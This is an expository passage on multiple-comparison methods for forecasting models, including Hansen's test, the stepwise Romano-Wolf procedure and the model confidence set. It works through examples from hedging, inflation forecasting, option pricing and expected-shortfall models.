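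Hansen's test also discounts models that are clearly worse than the benchmark. The Reality Check treats every rival as if it were as good as the benchmark, so an analyst can raise the p-value by adding bad models. For example, suppose one rival beats the benchmark by 2.5 standard errors and 99 others trail it by 5. If the 100 results are independent and all rivals count equally, the p-value is 0.46, compared with 0.006 if the 99 weaker rivals are left out.

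Under the discounting rule in Haddock (2020), *Reexamining Metallgesellschaft's Hedging Policy*, a rival counts as hopeless if it trails the benchmark by at least √(2 ln ln *T*) standard errors, where *T* is the number of periods. For 250 days, the threshold is 1.85 standard errors. In the resampling, the test leaves a hopeless rival's average where it is instead of raising it to the benchmark's level, so that rival almost never sets the maximum. Programs usually also report an upper-bound p-value that discounts no rivals and a lower-bound p-value that discounts every rival that trails at all.

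Haddock applies the test to the hedging failure of Metallgesellschaft, a German conglomerate. In the early 1990s, its US subsidiary sold fixed-price contracts to deliver about 160 million barrels of petroleum products, hedged them one-for-one with short-term futures and swaps, and lost more than a billion dollars. Critics argued that a smaller hedge would have carried less risk. Haddock compares the one-for-one hedge, as the benchmark, with hedge ratios from 0 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. The benchmark comes from the company's own policy rather than from the data. Neighbouring hedge ratios give very similar results, which the bootstrap takes into account.

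Haddock uses squared, absolute and lopsided losses. Under the lopsided one, losing a dollar counts 99 times as much as gaining one. Squared loss penalises a profitable month as heavily as an equally unprofitable one. Haddock argues that the company would not have wanted that, because it hoped to profit from its futures.

### Finding all the winners

A rejection by the Reality Check or Hansen's test shows that at least one model beats the benchmark. Esposito (2017) points out in *Model Selection in a Multi-Hypothesis Test Setting* that neither test identifies the full set of winners. Joseph Romano and Michael Wolf solved this in 2005 with a stepwise version. It rejects the null hypothesis for every model whose statistic exceeds the critical value for the maximum, removes those models, recalculates the critical value for the rest, and repeats until it rejects no more. The critical value falls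 at each step because the maximum of fewer statistics tends to be smaller.

Suppose that five rivals lead the benchmark by 3.10, 2.20, 2.00, 1.20 and −0.50 standard errors. If all six models' losses have equal variances and equal correlations, the 5% critical values in a long record are as follows:

| Step | Rivals left | Joint critical value | Holm's critical value | Largest remaining lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
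| 1 | 5 | 2.23 | 2.33 | 3.10 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.16 | 2.24 | 2.20 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.06 | 2.13 | 2.00 |

The stepwise method finds two winners. Holm's method finds only one, because the second statistic, 2.20, is below its cutoff of 2.24. The stepwise method finds more because it uses the correlation of 0.5 between any two differentials, which exists because all five rivals are compared with the same benchmark.

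### The model confidence set

Many tournaments have no natural benchmark. Hansen, Lunde and Nason (2011), in *The Model Confidence Set*, propose a method that treats all the models alike and returns a set built to contain the best one with a chosen probability. The best model is the one with the lowest expected loss, and several models can tie for best. The algorithm is:

1. Start with all the models.
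2. Test the null hypothesis that all remaining models have the same expected loss.
3. If the test rejects, eliminate the worst model and return to step 2.
4. If the test does not reject, stop. The remaining models are the confidence set.

One suitable test divides the difference in average loss between each pair of remaining models by its standard error, and uses the largest absolute value as its statistic. This is the Diebold-Mariano statistic for the pair with the largest standardized difference, but its critical value accounts for all the other comparisons. If the test rejects, the procedure eliminates the worse model in that pair. A second version compares each model's average loss with the average across all remaining models. Both versions use a block bootstrap to calculate critical values.

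The elimination rule has to match the test. A joint test can reject equality because of many small differences, none convincing on its own, which gives no good reason to eliminate any particular model. Hansen and his co-authors compare this to knowing that a murder has taken place without knowing who did it. Using the largest single difference as the test statistic avoids the problem, because the difference that causes the rejection also identifies the model to remove.

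In an example with a long record, four models have average losses of 1.00 (A), 1.10 (B), 1.24 (C) and 1.25 (D), and the standard error of the difference between any two is 0.10. The p-values then come from the same distribution that the Nemenyi test uses, so the example needs no bootstrap.

| Round | Models | Most different pair | Statistic | p-value | Model to eliminate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
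| 1 | A, B, C, D | A and D | 2.5 | 0.060 | D |
| 2 | A, B, C | A and C | 2.4 | 0.043 | C |
| 3 | A, B | A and B | 1.0 | 0.317 | B |

At the 10% level, the test rejects in rounds 1 and 2 and stops in round 3, so the 90% confidence set is A and B. At the 5% level, it stops in round 1, because 0.060 is above 0.05. The 95% set therefore contains all four models.

The p-value falls from 0.060 to 0.043 in round 2 because three models produce large gaps by chance less often than four. C still stays in the 95% set, because the procedure stops after round 1. Hansen and his co-authors therefore define a model's p-value as the largest p-value up to and including the round that would eliminate it. This gives 0.060 for both D and C, and 0.317 for B. A is the last model left, so its p-value is 1 by convention. A model belongs to the 95% set exactly when its p-value is at least 0.05.

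Errors do not accumulate over the repeated tests. With enough data, the procedure eliminates all the inferior models before it could eliminate a best one. Once only the best models remain, the null hypothesis is true, so the next test rejects it at most 5% of the time. If the test does not reject, the procedure stops.

### How to read a confidence set

A model's presence in the set means only that the data don't show it to be worse than the best model. B's p-value of 0.317 is not a 31.7% probability that B is the best model, just as an ordinary p-value is not the probability of the null hypothesis. The set depends on the loss function and on which models are compared, and if all of them are poor, it will contain the least poor.

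When the data contain little information, the equality test has little power and stops early, which leaves a large set. Hansen and colleagues regard this as a strength, because a method that always named one winner would hide the uncertainty. They simulated tournaments of 100 models over 250 days, with expected losses spread evenly between the best and the worst. The table shows the average number of models in the 90% set:

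| Gap between best and worst, in standard deviations of daily loss | Uncorrelated losses | Losses with correlation 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.0 | 97.2 |
| 0.32 | 59.9 | 15.0 |
| 0.63 | 32.3 | 7.9 |
| 1.26 | 17.0 | 4.0 |
| 2.53 | 8.8 | 2.1 |

High correlation shrinks the set for the same reason that pairing helps when comparing two models. Whenever a single model was best, it stayed in the set in at least 97% of these simulations. When all 100 models were equally good, the set kept all of them about 88% of the time, slightly less than the intended 90%. In another simulation, nine of ten models were worse than the best by 0.2 standard deviations, and eliminating all nine took about 800 observations, or more than three years of daily trading data.

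A dispute about forecasting US inflation shows the effect on real data. James Stock and Mark Watson found in 1999 that forecasts based on unemployment beat a no-change forecast that repeated the previous month's inflation rate. Andrew Atkeson and Lee Ohanian found in 2001 that such forecasts could not beat a no-change forecast that repeated the previous year's rate. Hansen and colleagues put 19 forecasts into one tournament, including both no-change forecasts.

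For consumer prices in 1970–1983, when inflation was volatile, the 75% set contained seven models and excluded both no-change forecasts. In 1984–1996, when inflation was calm, it contained 18 of the 19, excluding only the monthly no-change forecast. The yearly no-change forecast had the lowest error. The two papers disagreed largely because they used different benchmarks.

The 90% set for the later period contains all 19 models. Even the monthly forecast stayed in, with a p-value of 0.122, although its root mean squared error was 2.14 against 1.21 for the yearly forecast. The forecasts are for a year ahead, so their errors overlap, and the 153 months contain fewer than 13 separate years.

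### A tournament of 28 option-pricing models

Cummins and Esposito (2025), in *Appraising Model Complexity in Option Pricing*, use the method to test whether more complicated models perform better. They start from Steven Heston's 1993 model, in which the volatility of the underlying moves randomly around a long-run level. The 27 other models are extensions of it or alternatives to it. Some add jumps in the price or volatility, some add a second volatility factor, and others change the equation that drives volatility. The data are S&P 500 options on 1,445 days. Each model gets one loss per day, so options that share a price move do not count as separate observations.

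The authors built an 85% confidence set for each of four measures. Two are measures of pricing error. The third is the error of a hedge that uses only the underlying, and the fourth is whether the volatility implied by option prices moves as the model's equations require.

| Measure | Models in the set, out of 28 | Heston's model |
|---|---|---|
| Pricing, likelihood | 6 | eliminated |
| Pricing, root mean squared error | 7 | eliminated |
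| Delta hedging | 11 | in the set |
| Consistency of implied volatility | 6 | narrowly eliminated (p = 0.140) |

Only three models are in all four sets. In one, the logarithm of volatility varies around a long-run level. Another adds a single term to Heston's equation to keep volatility away from zero. The third adds downward price jumps that become more frequent when volatility is high.

Other additions did worse. Models whose price jumps arrive at a constant rate were eliminated on every measure. Models with jumps in volatility survived only in the hedging set, and their average hedging errors were very slightly higher than those of the same models without such jumps. A second volatility factor improved pricing, but models with one failed on hedging and consistency.

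The hedging set is the largest because the models hedge almost equally well. Its 11 members have average errors between 17.70 and 17.78 hundredths of a percent of the strike price. The hedging loss is also the variance of the errors across one day's options, so that day's average error does not affect it.

Elimination depends on the standard error as well as on the size of the difference. One two-factor model had an average hedging error of 19.54 and a p-value of 0.121, while a one-factor model had an error of 17.83 and a p-value of 0.085. A 90% set would have kept the two-factor model despite its larger error and eliminated the one-factor model. Ranking the models by p-value, as Cummins and Esposito do, is therefore questionable. They also describe the p-value as the probability that a model belongs to the set, which the definition does not support.

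They acknowledge that strict control of the family-wise error rate reduces power and suggest looser criteria for larger tournaments. Esposito's thesis develops a version of the confidence set that uses one such criterion, allowing a chosen number of false rejections.

### One set for each market regime

Two models can be equally good on average because one does better in calm markets and the other in crises. Bauer and Kazak (2025), in *Conditional Method Confidence Set*, group the days by a market state known when the forecast is made and run the algorithm separately on each group. In their simulations, ten models were equally accurate overall but ranked in opposite orders in two states. The ordinary procedure rarely eliminated any of them, while the sets for each state became smaller as the differences within that state grew.

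An older approach runs one joint test across all states and, if it rejects, picks the model with the lower average loss in each state. Bauer and Kazak simulated 500 days with two models that differed in one state and were equal in the other. With a large difference in the first state, the joint test rejected 99% of the time, and the rule then led to picking one model over the other in the second state too, even though they were equal there. A separate test in the second state rejected only about 5% of the time.

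They apply the method to 20 ways of forecasting expected shortfall for 30 large stocks. Banking regulators require stress tests based on the worst 252-day period for each of several risk factors, and these periods serve as the states. No daily loss function can score expected shortfall alone, but one can score it together with the threshold where the worst losses begin. Models based on extreme value theory, which give very cautious forecasts, dropped out for every stock and stress period. Otherwise, the set of surviving models varied widely across stocks and periods.

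That variation may partly be noise, because the forecasts concern the worst 2.5% of days, and a 252-day period contains only about six of them if the threshold is right. The 5% error rate also applies to each set separately, so across five stress periods the chance of excluding a best model from at least one set can be as high as 25%.

### Compared with corrected signed-rank tests

All of these joint procedures test mean losses, but the signed-rank test does not. In the earlier example, where the loss differential is +1 on nine days out of ten and −9 on the tenth, the two models have equal mean losses. The signed-rank test nearly always favours one of them, whereas a confidence set will usually keep both.

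An analyst could use corrected signed-rank tests to build a set by keeping every model that no other model significantly beats. For the three models that beat one another in a circle, that set is empty, because each loses significantly to another. The model confidence set keeps all three because their average losses are identical. It can never be empty, because the procedure never removes the last model.

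The joint procedures also handle dependence over time without splitting the record, if the blocks are long enough. Hansen and colleagues used 12-month blocks for the inflation forecasts and got similar results with blocks of six and nine months. Modelling the dependence between models often gains little. With ten models whose losses are equally correlated, the largest pairwise statistic must exceed 3.16 in the first round, compared with 3.26 under Bonferroni's correction for 45 tests. The gain is larger when many of the models are nearly identical.

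The signed-rank test has the advantage in short records. Its p-values are exact if the differentials are independent and symmetric, although correcting for many pairs still requires a minimum number of observations. The bootstrap relies on a large-sample approximation, and in simulations by Hansen and colleagues the confidence set fell short of its stated coverage in very short samples. The confidence set is also unsuited to testing whether the seventh-best model beats the eighth, because it concerns only the best.

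Computing time is rarely a reason to prefer either method, because the bootstrap resamples the losses and doesn't refit the models. With 20 models and 1,000 resamples, the computer calculates 20,000 averages and can reuse them in every round. The *References* page in the documentation for arch, a Python package, lists the papers behind one of its modules, and these papers cover all four procedures.

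Heavy tails are a problem for the joint procedures. The theory of the model confidence set requires loss differentials whose distribution does not change over time and that have slightly more than two finite moments. The exchange-rate forecasts that Frederiksen and colleagues studied had differentials with a tail index of about 1.5, too low to meet the moment condition. The signed-rank test does not require finite moments, but it does require symmetry, and those differentials were lopsided.

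Neither method can detect a rare disaster from a single example. Suppose two hedges, A and B, have identical losses on 249 days, and B loses 1,000 more than A on the 250th. The mean differential is 4 and its standard error is also 4, so the statistic is 1 and B stays in the confidence set. If B had lost a million more than A, the statistic would still be 1, because the standard error grows as fast as the mean. The signed-rank test uses only the one non-zero differential, so its p-value is 1.
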